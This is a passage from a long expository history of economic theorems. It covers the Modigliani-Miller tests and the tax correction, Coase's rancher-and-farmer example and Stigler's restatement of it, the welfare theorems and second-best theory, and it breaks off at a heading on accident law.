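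Modigliani and Miller first compared each firm's after-tax return, counting payments to lenders as well as shareholders, with the share of debt in its total value. They counted preferred stock, which promises a fixed dividend, as debt. If debt were a cheap source of money, firms with more of it should show lower returns. In both industries, each additional percentage point of debt went with a rise of 0.006 percentage points in the return. The standard errors, which measure how much the estimates would typically vary by chance, were 0.008 for the utilities and 0.024 for the oil companies. Neither estimate differs significantly from zero, which is consistent with Proposition I's prediction of no relationship. They also looked for the U-shaped curve that would appear if some mix of debt and equity were best, and did not find it.

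These figures count against the net-income method. At the bond yields of the time, about 3.5 percent, it implies slopes of roughly −0.05 for the oil companies and −0.02 for the utilities, each more than two standard errors from the estimate. Durand's super premium is harder to rule out. A premium of one percentage point would give the oil companies a slope of about −0.02, only one standard error from the estimate, although the utilities' figures fit that premium less well.

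The second comparison concerned Proposition II. Among the oil companies, as debt rose from zero to the same amount as equity, the return on shares rose by 5.1 percentage points, where the proposition predicted just over 5. Among the utilities it rose by 1.7 points, against a prediction of just over 2. The conventional view predicted almost no increase over this range. Part of the close agreement with the proposition may be due to arithmetic, because both the return on shares and the ratio of debt to equity have the value of the shares in the denominator. If a firm's share price is temporarily low, both figures are high, so they will tend to rise together even if the proposition is false. Modigliani and Miller acknowledged this and reported that they had found no satisfactory alternative test.

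The tests had other weaknesses. The theorem concerns expected profits, but the data contained only the actual profits of one or two years. Modigliani and Miller conceded that treating all the oil companies as one risk class was at best approximately right. Utilities with more debt also paid out a smaller share of their profits as dividends, so the data could not cleanly separate the effects of debt and dividends. Dividing by total value could bias the first comparison in the theorem's favour, so Modigliani and Miller repeated it using the firms' book values and again found no significant sign that debt raised a firm's value. They concluded that the evidence was broadly consistent with their model and that much more testing was needed.

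### Durand's objections

Modigliani later said in an interview that the proof had been so long because it contradicted what professors of corporate finance taught, and "we were threatening to take the bread away". Pagano (2005), in *The Modigliani-Miller Theorems*, quotes the remark and Modigliani's regret for the business students who had to read the result.

Durand, the best-known early critic, accused Modigliani and Miller in a 1959 comment of trying to be pure and practical at once. He said they had started from a perfect market and had not gone far enough towards the real one. He doubted that investors could carry out the trades in the proof. Someone who buys shares with borrowed money faces legal limits on such loans and may have to sell at a bad moment if prices fall. A shareholder in L has neither problem, since L does the borrowing.

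Durand's 1952 argument makes the objection more precise. If insurance companies want safe bonds and may not buy shares, a firm can sell them bonds at a good price. In a perfect market, individuals would compete with the firm by buying shares in U and issuing safe debt of their own, until firms no longer profited from the premium for safety. Durand doubted that individuals had enough money to do this. The disagreement is therefore about who can borrow, how much and at what interest rate.

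Modigliani and Miller had anticipated much of this with a comparison to a dairy farmer. Butterfat costs more per pound than whole milk, but a farmer can't gain by skimming it off, because the thinner milk that remains sells for less. Suppose many people eat in restaurants that by law may serve only cream. Cream becomes more expensive relative to skimmed milk, which benefits people who like skimmed milk, but the farmer still gains nothing by separating the two. The comparison is sound if plenty of other people can also separate milk at little cost. If only a few farmers own the equipment, they do gain, which is close to what Durand believed about companies.

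Modigliani and Miller therefore also needed evidence that other people could do the separating. They noted that brokers' loans to investors had not historically been noticeably more expensive than loans to companies. An investor who already owned bonds could sell some instead of borrowing. In the example, selling 500 of bonds at 5 percent gives up 25 a year in interest, the same as the cost of the loan. Investment trusts and holding companies could borrow on terms similar to those of other companies. These are reasonable grounds for expecting a large premium to attract competition, but they do not show that competition would remove it completely. Judging by the calculation for a 6 percent loan, even modest obstacles could leave a noticeable difference.

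Dividends were another point of dispute. If investors care about dividends, two firms with equal profits might differ in value because they pay out different amounts. *A Test of the Modigliani‐Miller Invariance Theorem and Arbitrage* reports that Modigliani and Miller replied in 1959 that dividend policy is irrelevant too. A firm that keeps 100 instead of paying it out has 100 more in assets, so in a perfect market its shares are worth 100 more in total, and a shareholder who wants cash can sell some. According to Pagano, Modigliani and Miller developed this second irrelevance result mainly to protect the first. In *The Modigliani-Miller Propositions After Thirty Years*, Miller (1988) regarded the proof as settled but the empirical significance of Proposition I as less clear.

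### The tax correction of 1963

American companies could deduct interest but not dividends from their taxable profits, so borrowing reduced their taxes. Modigliani and Miller accounted for this in 1958 and concluded that the gain was small. In 1963 they published a correction because they had valued the tax saving wrongly.

Suppose the tax rate t is 50 percent. U earns 1,000 and keeps 500 after tax, which is worth 5,000 if investors require a 10 percent return. L now has only 2,000 of debt at 5 percent, so it pays 100 in interest and 450 in tax. Its lenders and shareholders together receive 550, 50 more than U's owners. Under the 1958 formula, firms in the same class are worth the same multiple of their expected after-tax income, so L would be worth 5,500.

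That formula contradicts Modigliani and Miller's own hypothesis about risk classes. If both firms' profits halve to 500, U's after-tax income falls by half, from 500 to 250, but L's falls only from 550 to 300. The two incomes are no longer proportional, because L saves 50 in tax in both years. As long as L always earns enough to use the deduction, the saving is as safe as the debt, so investors should discount it at the interest rate of 5 percent. That makes the saving worth 1,000 and L worth 6,000.

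Arbitrage gives the same answer. Ten percent of L's equity pays 45 in a normal year and 20 in the bad one. An investor can get the same income by buying 10 percent of U for 500 and borrowing 100, if we ignore personal taxes. That takes 400 of the investor's own money, so L's entire equity must be worth 4,000, to which the debt adds 2,000. In general, the yearly saving is t × r_D × D, and dividing it by r_D gives the corrected formula:

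V_L = V_U + tD.

The correction changed the advice substantially. In 1958, Modigliani and Miller calculated that, with a tax rate of 50 percent and an interest rate of 4 percent, a project needed to earn 20 percent before tax if the firm paid for it with new shares and 16 percent if it borrowed. They stressed that the difference was small. With the corrected formula, the figure for borrowing falls to 10 percent. Durand had valued the tax saving in the same way as the 1958 paper when he applied the operating-income method in 1952 to a company with $5 million of debt and a 40 percent tax rate. He found a gain of $0.8 million, while the corrected formula gives $2 million.

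The correction also changed the prediction for the first of the 1958 regressions. If the tax saving is worth tD, after-tax returns should fall slightly as debt increases, with a slope of about −0.025 for the oil companies and −0.01 for the utilities at a 50 percent tax rate. Both figures lie within two standard errors of the estimates. The data that had seemed to confirm a slope of zero were therefore also compatible with the new prediction, largely because the estimates were too imprecise to distinguish between the two.

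Under the formula, at a tax rate of 50 percent, every extra dollar of debt adds 50 cents to a firm's value, however much the firm has already borrowed. If a firm like U could pay out its whole profit of 1,000 as interest, it would owe no tax, and at a 10 percent discount rate it would be worth 10,000 instead of 5,000. The formula therefore implies that firms should finance themselves almost entirely with debt, but Pagano notes that American companies borrowed much less than that.

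Modigliani and Miller did not recommend such extreme borrowing. In 1958 they observed that lenders eventually refuse to lend more and that personal taxes can favour firms that retain their profits, and in 1963 they argued that firms need to keep some borrowing power in reserve. But their formula did not include these considerations, so firms could not use it to calculate how much debt they should have. Other economists looked to the costs of bankruptcy to explain what limits borrowing, while Miller argued in 1977 that the taxes investors pay on interest could cancel the advantage of debt.

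## From Coase's 1960 article to Stigler's 1966 "Coase theorem"

Modigliani and Miller numbered their propositions and proved them. The British economist Ronald Coase presented what became the Coase theorem less formally, as one step in an argument about externalities, and supported it with a worked example about cattle. George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, named it a theorem in a 1966 textbook, in a sentence that left out the hypothesis Coase's conclusion depended on.

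### Radio frequencies and a noisy confectioner

In the 1950s Coase was studying broadcasting in the United States, where the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) decided which stations could use which frequencies. Leo Herzel, a law student at Chicago, had proposed in 1951 that the FCC lease frequencies to the highest bidders instead. Coase liked the proposal but saw that an auction would not make the winner pay for interfering with broadcasts on neighbouring frequencies. In a 1956 lecture he reluctantly conceded that one organization, presumably the FCC, might have to own and lease out every frequency.

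Three years later, Coase (1959) gave another answer in *The Federal Communications Commission*, arguing that stations could settle interference among themselves if they had clear rights and could trade them. His example was an English lawsuit of 1879, *Sturges v. Bridgman*. A doctor built a consulting room against the premises of a confectioner, whose machinery then disturbed his work, and the court ordered the confectioner to stop. Coase supposed that working elsewhere would cost the doctor $200 and that stopping the machinery would cost the confectioner $100. The doctor would not sell his right for less than $200, and the confectioner would not pay more than $100, so the machinery would stay off. If the confectioner had won the case, the doctor would have paid him between $100 and $200 to turn it off, so the machinery would have stopped whoever won.

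Coase wrote that the parties could reach this result by bargaining if it was "worthwhile to incur the costs involved in negotiation". That condition is too weak. Suppose the lawyers charge $30. A bargain is still worthwhile, but it is needed only if the confectioner wins. The machinery stops whoever wins, but if the confectioner wins, stopping it takes $30 worth of lawyers' time, so the two outcomes are not the same.

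Medema (2024), in *What Happened on Blackstone Avenue?*, found this objection in a letter to Coase from his friend Duncan Black, an economist who studied committees and voting. Black also warned that bargaining within groups was hopelessly complicated. Coase's first draft has not survived, but Medema infers from the letters that Coase added his warnings about transaction costs in response. In the printed article, Coase concedes in a footnote that transactions are not costless, so the most efficient arrangement may never come about. He also concedes that when smoke harms many people, the market may be too costly to use. The footnote contradicts the claim in the main text, and Coase did not resolve this until the following year.

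### The evening at Aaron Director's house

Aaron Director, who edited the journal that published the article, had a different objection. He accepted Coase's result if the amount of harm was fixed. But if the confectioner could vary his output and was not liable for the vibrations, Director expected him to ignore them and make too much candy. He compared this with the early American Middle West, where courts had excused ranchers whose cattle destroyed crops. Surely, he wrote, the result was too much cattle raising and too little farming. Other Chicago economists also objected, and one, Reuben Kessel, wanted the passage removed. Coase kept it, and when Stigler invited him to give a paper at Chicago, he agreed on condition that he could also defend his argument.

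He did so at Director's house on Blackstone Avenue, in front of about twenty people, including Stigler and Milton Friedman. No vote took place, although in Stigler's well-known account the group voted twenty to one against Coase at the start of the evening and twenty-one to none for him at the end. Medema reports that Coase called the vote "pure fiction" but agreed that one at the start would have been as lopsided as Stigler said. Friedman thought Stigler had exaggerated but had the essentials right.

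Coase also had less persuading to do than the legend suggests. Director's letters show that the Chicago economists already accepted the result for fixed harm and expected an efficient outcome whenever the party causing the harm was liable. They disagreed with Coase only about cases where the amount of harm could vary and the party causing it was not liable. Coase remembered the turning point as a remark by Arnold Harberger, who saw that Friedman's side would lose unless it could show that the liability rule changed the rancher's marginal cost.

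The idea caused less surprise elsewhere. Ralph Turvey, a former student of Coase's, had published something very similar in 1957. Medema quotes James Buchanan, Coase's colleague at the University of Virginia, who found Coase's idea "almost self-evident".

It is unclear which version the Chicago economists accepted. Stigler recalled in 1988 that Coase had asked them to imagine a world without transaction costs. Coase's recollection in 2001 suggests that he showed how much depended on this assumption only when he wrote the argument up. Medema thinks Coase's listeners probably left believing that the result held even when bargaining was costly. He points out that Director never raises the matter in his letters and that Chicago economists of the time usually ignored such costs. This evidence is reasonable but indirect, since nobody recorded the conversation.

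### The rancher and the farmer

Director urged Coase to write a fuller version. Most economists of the time, following Arthur Pigou's *The Economics of Welfare*, concluded that a smoky factory should pay for the damage, pay a tax equal to it, or move away. In *The Problem of Social Cost*, Coase (1960) objected that this treats the harm as running in one direction, when stopping the smoke would also harm the factory, and he saw the problem as how to avoid the more serious harm.

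He took his main example from Director's letter. A rancher's cattle stray onto a neighbouring farm, where crops sell for $1 a ton. One steer destroys 1 ton a year, two destroy 3, three destroy 6 and four destroy 10, so the first steer adds $1 of damage, the second $2, the third $3 and the fourth $4. A fence costs $9 a year, so it is worth building only if the rancher has four or more steers.

Coase did not say what a steer is worth, so suppose each one earns the rancher $2.50 a year after other expenses, the pasture can feed three, and the farm earns $20 a year when no cattle stray. If the rancher is liable for the damage, he keeps a second steer, because it earns $2.50 and adds $2 to what he owes the farmer. A third would add $3, so he stops at two and pays the farmer a total of $3 a year.

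If the rancher is not liable, he would keep three steers unless paid to keep fewer. The farmer would pay up to $3 to be rid of the third steer, and the rancher would accept anything above $2.50, so they can agree. The farmer would pay only $2 to be rid of the second, which is not enough, so the herd is again two. To keep the third steer, the rancher would have to turn down the farmer's $3, and Coase's central point was that this costs him as much as paying $3.

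| | Rancher liable | Rancher not liable |
|---|---|---|
| Herd | 2 steers | 2 steers |
| Payment | Rancher pays farmer $3 | Farmer pays rancher $2.50 to $3 |
| Rancher's income | $2 | $7.50 to $8 |
| Farmer's income | $20 | $14 to $14.50 |
| Combined income | $22 | $22 |

The law greatly affects how much each neighbour earns, but it doesn't change the size of the herd or the neighbours' combined income. No other herd size would make their combined income higher.

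Sometimes the best solution is not to plant the crop. In another of Coase's examples, a crop worth $12 costs $10 to grow, and the cattle destroy $3 worth of it. If the rancher is liable, he would pay the farmer up to $3 to stop planting, and the farmer would accept anything over $2. If the rancher is not liable, the remaining crop sells for only $9, so the farmer stops planting without being paid to.

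Coase also answered an objection about blackmail that David Cavers, a Harvard law professor, had raised with him in 1959. Suppose the pasture has room for a fourth steer and the rancher threatens to buy one. The farmer would expect to spend $9 on a fence, and would pay the rancher up to $6 to keep only two steers. The rancher would give up $5 by agreeing, so they still settle on two steers, but the farmer pays more. Coase called such manoeuvres "preliminaries to an agreement" that do not affect the final position. He was right about the size of the herd, but the manoeuvre itself wastes money if the rancher has to buy the fourth steer to make the threat believable.

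Medema divides Coase's conclusion into two claims. The efficiency claim is that bargaining leads to the outcome with the greatest total value. The invariance claim is that this outcome is the same whoever holds the legal right at first. Medema finds three explicit assumptions behind these claims: the rancher and the farmer sell their products in perfectly competitive markets, the pricing system works without cost, and the law has assigned the relevant rights. If the law had not assigned them, neither neighbour would know who has to pay whom.

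Coase also assumed that two people who can both gain from a bargain will agree on a price. In the example, they have 50 cents to divide, and each would like all of it. Later critics attacked this assumption, and others showed that invariance needs further conditions when the right makes its holder noticeably richer.

### When bargaining is costly

The negotiation argument takes up only 14 of the article's 44 pages, by Medema's count. On page 15, Coase called costless transactions "a very unrealistic assumption" and dropped it. He thought transaction costs were often high enough to prevent bargains that people would otherwise make.

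A small contracting cost can prevent the bargain between the rancher and the farmer. Reducing the herd from three steers to two raises their combined income by 50 cents. If a contract costs $1, they will not sign one, and the size of the herd will depend on the law. The rancher will keep two steers if he is liable and three if he is not.

But making the rancher liable is not always the better rule. On the land where the crop costs $10 to grow, a farmer compensated for all the damage keeps planting, although stopping would leave the two neighbours together $1 better off. If a contract costs more than $1, it is better here for the rancher not to be liable. Nobody can choose the right rule from the theorem alone, because the choice depends on the value of the crops and cattle and the cost of contracts.

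Coase drew the same lesson for courts. The judges in *Sturges v. Bridgman* believed they were deciding how people would use the land, but Coase argued that this was true only if a bargain would cost more than it gained. In such cases, he wanted judges to understand the economic effects of their decisions and to take them into account as far as they could without making the law too uncertain.

He also compared other ways of dealing with harm. One firm could buy both properties and replace the bargain with a manager's decision, though running a large and varied firm has costs. The government could regulate, sometimes more cheaply than private parties could bargain, but its officials are fallible, face political pressure and have no competitors. Another option is to do nothing, if every remedy costs more than the harm. Coase believed that economists had overestimated the advantages of regulation,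 but he wrote that this belief did not establish where regulation should end, and that regulation could well improve matters when smoke affects many people. He thought sound policy required "a patient study" of how markets, firms and governments handle such problems in practice.

### Stigler's sentence

Coase summarized the cattle example by saying that the final result, which maximizes the value of production, does not depend on the legal position "if the pricing system is assumed to work without cost". In the third edition of his textbook *The Theory of Price* (1966), Stigler wrote that according to the Coase theorem "under perfect competition private and social costs will be equal".

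In Pigou's terms, the private cost of a third steer is what the rancher gives up by keeping it, and the social cost also includes any loss to other people. The two are equal if the rancher has to take the $3 of ruined crops into account, as he does in both columns of the table. Stigler's conclusion is therefore a version of the efficiency claim. His sentence does not mention invariance, although Medema (2011) notes in *A case of mistaken identity* that Stigler emphasized it whenever he discussed the theorem.

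The hypotheses changed more. Stigler's only condition was perfect competition, and he did not mention assigned rights or costless transactions. He may have meant "perfect competition" to include them, but he did not say so, and the term usually does not. Thousands of ranchers and farmers can take the prices of beef and grain as given while a contract between any two neighbours still costs $1. The third steer then stays on the pasture, and private and social costs differ, so Stigler's sentence is false under the usual meaning of the term. Coase argued in 1988 that perfect competition is unnecessary if transactions cost nothing. By his account, Stigler had kept an unnecessary hypothesis and dropped the necessary one.

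The new mention of perfect competition also suggested a market with many traders, whereas Coase had described two neighbours making a deal. Stigler still used a rancher and a farmer as his example, and he warned that the theorem might fail when large numbers of people were involved. Medema thinks Stigler had in mind a few neighbours who sell their products in competitive markets, which a student who remembered only the theorem's wording would not know.

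Other writers changed the wording again. Medema (2011), in *The Coase Theorem*, quotes several of their versions and points out that Coase never stated a "theorem". Charles Baird's 1975 version requires only that the costs of exchange be "sufficiently low". In the cattle example, a cost of $1 is not low enough, even though the neighbours earn $22 between them. Stewart Schwab's 1988 version extends the conclusion, so that a change in the law alters neither efficiency nor the distribution of wealth. That can be true of people who already have a contract and can adjust its price, but a change in the law shifts at least $5.50 between the rancher and the farmer.

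Stigler's reason for calling the result a theorem is uncertain. Medema suggests that the label may have been only a flourish, since Stigler liked provocative phrases and admired the idea enough to compare Coase with Archimedes. But Medema thinks it more likely that Stigler wanted to present the result as a corollary of the first welfare theorem. That theorem assumes that there are no externalities, and if competition often eliminated them, economists would have less reason to worry about the assumption. *Why Is "Stigler's Coase Theorem" Stiglerian?* (2018) offers a third explanation, that Stigler found Coase's message important but unscientific in its original form, and made it a theorem to give it scientific standing. Medema found nothing in Stigler's extensive papers at the University of Chicago that settles the matter.

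## The welfare theorems as a case for free markets, 1956 to the 2000s

Economists restated the welfare theorems as freely as Stigler had Coase's argument, often in the same books that prove them. Ross Starr's 1997 textbook, one of several Blaug quotes, calls the first theorem "a mathematical statement of Adam Smith's notion of the invisible hand". *Microeconomic Theory* (1995), a graduate textbook by Mas-Colell, Whinston and Green, repeatedly describes the theorem as a formal version of Smith's claims. Franklin Fisher wrote in 2003 that the two theorems are "in a real sense, the foundations of Western capitalism".

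In his entry on welfare economics in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics, Allan Feldman introduced the first theorem under the heading "Laissez-Faire Leads to the Common Good". The heading changes both the hypotheses and the conclusion of the theorem. Laissez-faire is a policy, whereas the hypotheses describe an economy. A government that leaves a monopoly alone is practising laissez-faire, but the theorem does not cover monopolies. Barone's planning ministry could satisfy the hypotheses without laissez-faire.

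"The common good" also means more than Pareto efficiency. Feldman is right that nobody would want society to settle for an inefficient outcome, because everyone prefers some alternative, but that doesn't make every efficient outcome better than every inefficient one. In the rice and beans economy, Ann ends up with 9.5 kilos of each food and Ben with half a kilo of each, which is efficient. It would be inefficient if they had 4 kilos of each food apiece and let the other 2 kilos of each rot, but Ben's utility would be 16 instead of 0.25, and many people would prefer that outcome.

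Feldman knew the theorem's limits. He called it "mathematically true but nevertheless objectionable". His objections included monopoly and externalities, but he found its neglect of distribution the most troubling. Eric Maskin told the Kent Clark Center, which polls academic economists, that the theorem is "essentially a formalization of the invisible hand", but added that monopoly power and externalities often make laissez-faire unwarranted. In the same poll, Larry Samuelson complained that people too often emphasize the welfare theorems' conclusions and ignore their conditions.

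### What Adam Smith meant

In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Smith wrote that merchants prefer to invest at home because it is safer, and that by seeking their own profit there they are "led by an invisible hand" to benefit society without intending to. He used the phrase only once in the book. Equitable Growth's *The Invisible Hand and the System of Natural Liberty* (2014) agrees with the historian Philip Mirowski that Paul Samuelson's introductory textbook started, or at least greatly amplified, the habit of treating it as Smith's summary of how markets work. In a more technical book of 1947, Samuelson had warned that the theorems of welfare economics follow from assumptions that are not "meaningful refutable hypotheses about reality" (quoted in Hands (2013), *Mark Blaug on the normativity of welfare economics*).

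Blaug calls the idea that Smith stated an early version of the first theorem "a historical travesty". The theorem requires price-taking, which Augustin Cournot introduced in 1838, and Pareto efficiency, which dates from 1906. By competition, Smith meant rivalry in which sellers undercut and buyers outbid one another, and price-takers do neither. Smith also praised commercial society because its growth raised the living standards of even the poorest, and Blaug finds no concept of efficiency in the book. Khalil (2009), in *Making Sense of Adam Smith's Invisible Hand*, agrees that the invisible hand passage is not about the efficiency of markets.

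The attribution has serious defenders. In a 1973 book, the historian Samuel Hollander read Smith as a general equilibrium theorist. *Smith as 'General Equilibrium' Theorist* (O'Donnell 1990) calls this perhaps the most influential modern interpretation of Smith. Claude Hillinger points out that Smith expected profit-seeking to maximize the value of total output, and that the modern proof uses the same condition. Kennedy (2012) quotes Hillinger's argument to dispute it.

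Hillinger is right about the mathematics, and Feldman proves the theorem this way for an economy without consumers. But the argument works only if all firms take the same prices as given, a condition Smith did not state. He had part of the reasoning behind the theorem, but textbooks credit him with more.

This matters for policy because growth and efficiency can conflict. A patent gives an inventor a temporary monopoly, which makes the economy less efficient today because the inventor sells less at a higher price. Governments accept the loss because patents encourage inventors to disclose their ideas. William Baumol and Charles Wilson, whom Blaug quotes, think market economies "have little to brag about in terms of their static efficiency" and that other countries envy their growth. The first theorem adds nothing to a case for markets based on growth.

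Smith is not an authority for pure laissez-faire either. Jacob Viner concluded in a 1927 essay that Smith "saw a wide and elastic range of activity for government" (quoted in Conversable Economist's *The Wealth of Nations*, 2026).

### Are real markets close enough?

An economist who knows all the theorem's hypotheses can still use it to defend real markets by arguing that those markets come close to satisfying its hypotheses. Melvin Reder named this the good-approximation assumption in 1982 and identified it as a main element of Chicago economics. According to Reder, Chicago economists treated the prices and quantities they observed as close to competitive equilibrium unless they had good evidence to the contrary.

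H. Laurence Miller, no relation to the finance theorist, had put it more bluntly in 1962, writing that a Chicago economist "equates the actual and the ideal market". Medema, in *Identifying a "Chicago School" of Economics*, reports that Stigler objected to Miller's whole description of the school, saying that Chicago economists differed among themselves and shared much with the rest of the profession. Milton Friedman later said that Chicago stood for testing theories against evidence. If so, evidence should be able to overturn the good-approximation assumption.

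Some markets that are nearly competitive could well be nearly efficient. Suppose buyers will take Q units at a price of P = 100 − Q, and each unit costs 20 to make. Under competition the price is 20 and buyers take 80 units. The surplus, which is what the units are worth to buyers minus what they cost to make, is 3,200. If firms can use market power to charge 22, buyers take 78 units. The two lost units were worth about 21 each on average and would have cost 20, so the surplus falls by only 2. At a price of 30 it falls by 50. The loss grows with the square of the gap between price and cost, so a small gap does little harm.

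Arnold Harberger used this reasoning in 1954 to estimate that monopoly distortions in manufacturing had reduced welfare in the United States in the 1920s by about a tenth of one percent of national income. Keith Cowling and Dennis Mueller challenged his method in 1978 and obtained figures as high as 13 percent of corporate output. Blaug thinks the Chicago view is "almost certainly wrong", but he offers no measurement of his own.

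### When two things are wrong at once

Harberger's reasoning assumes that the economy has no other distortions. If each unit of the product also causes 40 of pollution damage, which the producers don't pay for, its full cost is 60. Under competition, firms still make 80 units. These are worth 4,800 to buyers and cost society 4,800, so the surplus after counting the damage is zero. If firms have some market power and charge 22, the surplus rises by 78 instead of falling by 2, because the units they no longer make cost society more than they were worth to buyers.

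A monopolist does better still, because it produces the efficient output of 40 units. It can sell another unit only by lowering its price on all of them, so its revenue from an extra unit is 100 − 2Q. It stops at 40 units, where this equals its private cost of 20. That output is efficient because the price buyers will pay has fallen to the full cost of 60.

| | Output | Price | Buyers' gain | Profit and tax revenue | Pollution damage | Surplus |
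|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monopoly | 40 | 60 | 800 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 800 |
| Competition | 80 | 20 | 3,200 | 0 | 3,200 | 0 |
| Competition, tax of 40 | 40 | 60 | 800 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 800 |
| Monopoly, tax of 40 | 20 | 80 | 200 | 1,200 | 800 | 600 |

Breaking up the monopoly makes the market more like the one in the theorem, but it eliminates the whole surplus. Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved a general result of this kind in "The General Theory of Second Best" (1956). If an economy cannot meet one of the conditions for efficiency, meeting the others is generally no longer the best policy, so an economy that meets nine of ten conditions is not necessarily better than one that meets eight.

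The result is also a problem for people who want governments to correct markets. *Equilibrium versus the Invisible Hand* describes how economists in the 1950s built a theory of market failure on the welfare theorems, in which good policy meant correcting each failure. In the table's last row, the government imposes a tax equal to the damage on the monopolist. That tax is the right remedy under competition, but here it reduces output too far and the surplus drops from 800 to 600. James Buchanan made this point about pollution taxes in 1969.

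The monopolist produces exactly the efficient output only because of the numbers in the example. If the damage were 10 per unit, competition would yield a surplus of 2,400 and monopoly only 2,000. The two surpluses are equal when the damage is 20 per unit. A regulator therefore has to know roughly how harmful the pollution is before deciding whether to promote competition.

Yew-Kwang Ng argued that when governments can't achieve even the second-best outcome, they should generally follow the ordinary efficiency rules one at a time. Lipsey (2012), in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory*, replied that the effect of any single policy change depends on its context. Another critic, in *Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory*, dismisses the whole approach as "filling imaginary economic boxes". Often nobody can measure all the distortions in an economy, but anyone claiming that the economy is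 close to the ideal would need the same measurements.

### Several equilibria, and prices that never settle

Arrow and Debreu had left open whether there is only one equilibrium and whether prices move towards it. Between 1972 and 1974, Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Debreu showed that the standard assumptions about individuals are not enough to settle either question.

Their results concern excess demand, the amount of a good that people want to consume minus the amount available. If everyone is rational and has convex preferences, total excess demand varies continuously with prices and depends only on relative prices. Its total value across all goods is zero, because people spend exactly what they have. Except at prices close to zero, rationality imposes no other restrictions. For any pattern with these properties, Debreu could construct an economy of such people that produces it, with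 no more people than goods.

Demand for a good can rise with its price, even when everyone behaves sensibly, because prices affect incomes as well as costs. When rice becomes more expensive, people who own rice become richer and may eat more of it. Supply can then equal demand at several different prices. Mas-Colell, Whinston and Green's textbook gives an example with two people and two goods in which markets clear when the first good is worth half as much as the second, the same, or twice as much. All three equilibria are efficient, but each person does best in a different one, and the first welfare theorem doesn't determine which will occur.

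In 1960, Herbert Scarf had already described an economy in which prices never settle. In a version of his example, Ann has 6 kilos of rice and wants equal amounts of rice and beans. Ben has 6 kilos of beans and wants equal amounts of beans and corn. Cara has 6 kilos of corn and wants equal amounts of corn and rice. If all prices are the same, everyone ends up with 3 kilos of each of the two foods they want, and all markets clear.

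Now suppose the price of rice doubles. Ann is richer and wants 4 kilos each of rice and beans. Ben still wants 3 kilos each of beans and corn, and Cara can afford only 2 kilos each of corn and rice. Together they want exactly 6 kilos of rice, so nothing pushes its price back down. But they want 7 kilos of beans and only 5 of corn, so beans become more expensive and corn cheaper, which then changes the demand for rice. If each price changes in proportion to the shortage or surplus, prices circle the equilibrium without ever reaching it.

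Such examples show only what can happen. If a rise in the price of any good always increases the demand for every other good, the equilibrium is unique and prices converge to it. Whether real economies are more like that case or like Scarf's is another empirical question. Fisher took this question seriously. His remark about the foundations of capitalism comes from a chapter called "Disequilibrium and Stability", and in a 1983 book he had criticized economists for analysing equilibria without explaining how economies reach them.

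### Imperfect information

Roemer distinguishes showing that the hypotheses fail from showing that markets are inefficient, and in 1986 Bruce Greenwald and Joseph Stiglitz tried to do the second. They argued that when people have imperfect information or some markets are missing, a government could almost always make everyone better off with suitable taxes and subsidies, even if it can observe no more about individuals than private firms can.

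Fire insurance illustrates the mechanism. Suppose a smoke alarm costs $100 a year and prevents $150 of damage. Insurers can't check who has a working alarm, so they charge every homeowner the same premium, which just covers the claims. Because the insurer pays for the damage, an alarm saves an insured owner only $10 worth of inconvenience, and nobody buys one. If the government pays $95 towards each alarm, funded by a $95 tax on every owner, everyone buys an alarm for the remaining $5 and premiums fall by $150. Each owner gains $10 + $150 − $5 − $95 = $60. A single insurer would have little reason to subsidize alarms sold in shops, because it would also be paying for its rivals' customers.

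Each owner's carelessness raises other people's premiums slightly, and nobody takes this into account. In a complete market, effects that work through prices cancel out, because a seller gains what a buyer loses from a small price rise. With imperfect information, price changes also affect how careful people are, or who applies for insurance and loans, and those effects do not cancel. A small enough tax or subsidy can therefore do more good than harm, because its benefit grows in proportion to its size, while the harm from distorting choices grows with the square of its size, as in Harberger's calculation.

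Critics reply that governments lack information too. In the example, officials don't need to know which owners have alarms, but they do need to know how much damage alarms prevent. If the figure were $50 instead of $150, the same policy would cost every owner $40. Greenwald and Stiglitz proved that a beneficial policy exists, not that officials would find it. Similarly, the second welfare theorem did not show that Lange's planning board could find the right prices. Officials may also have other aims. The Daily Economy's *'The Wealth of Nations' and 250 Years of Economists Missing the Point* (2026) warns that minor interventions add up to a system of control in the hands of "fallible politicians, not angels".

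This is a good reason not to derive a policy directly from the 1986 result, but it does not justify inferring from the first theorem that markets should be free. If both markets and governments fall short of the ideal, choosing between them requires comparing how each performs, as Coase had recommended.

### Transfers that nobody can avoid

Defenders of markets can use the second theorem to answer complaints about inequality, by arguing that the government can redistribute income with lump-sum transfers and leave prices to the market. Starr's textbook draws the strong conclusion that the public provision of housing, education, medical care and child care is "an unnecessary escape from market allocation mechanisms".

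But governments can rarely make useful lump-sum transfers. A tax on everyone whose surname begins with a vowel would be lump-sum if people couldn't change their names, but it would fall on rich and poor alike. To help the poor, a government must base the transfer on something connected with poverty, usually something people can change.

Suppose Dana can earn $2,000 in a 40-hour week and Eli can earn $400, and the government wants each to have $1,200. If it knew their abilities, it could charge Dana $800 however much she worked. But it sees only what people earn, so it takes $800 from anyone who earns $2,000 and gives $800 to anyone who earns $400. Dana can now work 8 hours, earn $400 and collect the grant. She still ends up with $1,200 and has 32 more hours of free time, but nobody pays the tax that funds the grants. Mas-Colell, Whinston and Green concede that the information a government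 would need about each individual is "extremely unlikely to be available in practice".

Baumol called the second theorem a "fairy tale" for a related reason. Governments make such transfers because they dislike the market's distribution, so people have an incentive to change their behaviour to receive more or pay less. Blaug finds this argument decisive, but it applies only to transfers that people can foresee. A government that redistributed land once, without warning, would come close to making a lump-sum transfer. But landowners who expected another redistribution would invest less, and Blaug rightly adds that the problem is worse in a growing economy, where future incomes depend on what people save and learn today.

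The second theorem remains true, but without lump-sum transfers it can't justify Starr's advice. Governments have to redistribute through taxes and benefits that alter behaviour, which puts them in the second-best world of Lipsey and Lancaster, where interfering with a market may do less harm than the alternatives. For example, a cash grant for people who can't walk may attract false claims, but free wheelchairs attract few because they are of little use to anyone else. Gareth Myles, whose textbook on public economics appeared in 1995, wrote that much of the subject begins with "the rejection of the practical value of the Second Theorem".

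## The Coase theorem in law and pollution policy, 1966 to the 1990s

Lawyers soon made more use of the Coase theorem than economists did. By Medema's count, law journals cited it about 109 times a year in the 1990s, while economics journals in the JSTOR archive cited it about 34 times a year. In *1966 and all that*, Medema (2014) describes three camps that began to form in the late 1960s. Some economists thought Coase's result was correct but had little practical use, some used it to explain and devise policy for many kinds of externality, and others tried to prove it wrong.

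### Accidents and efficient legal rules

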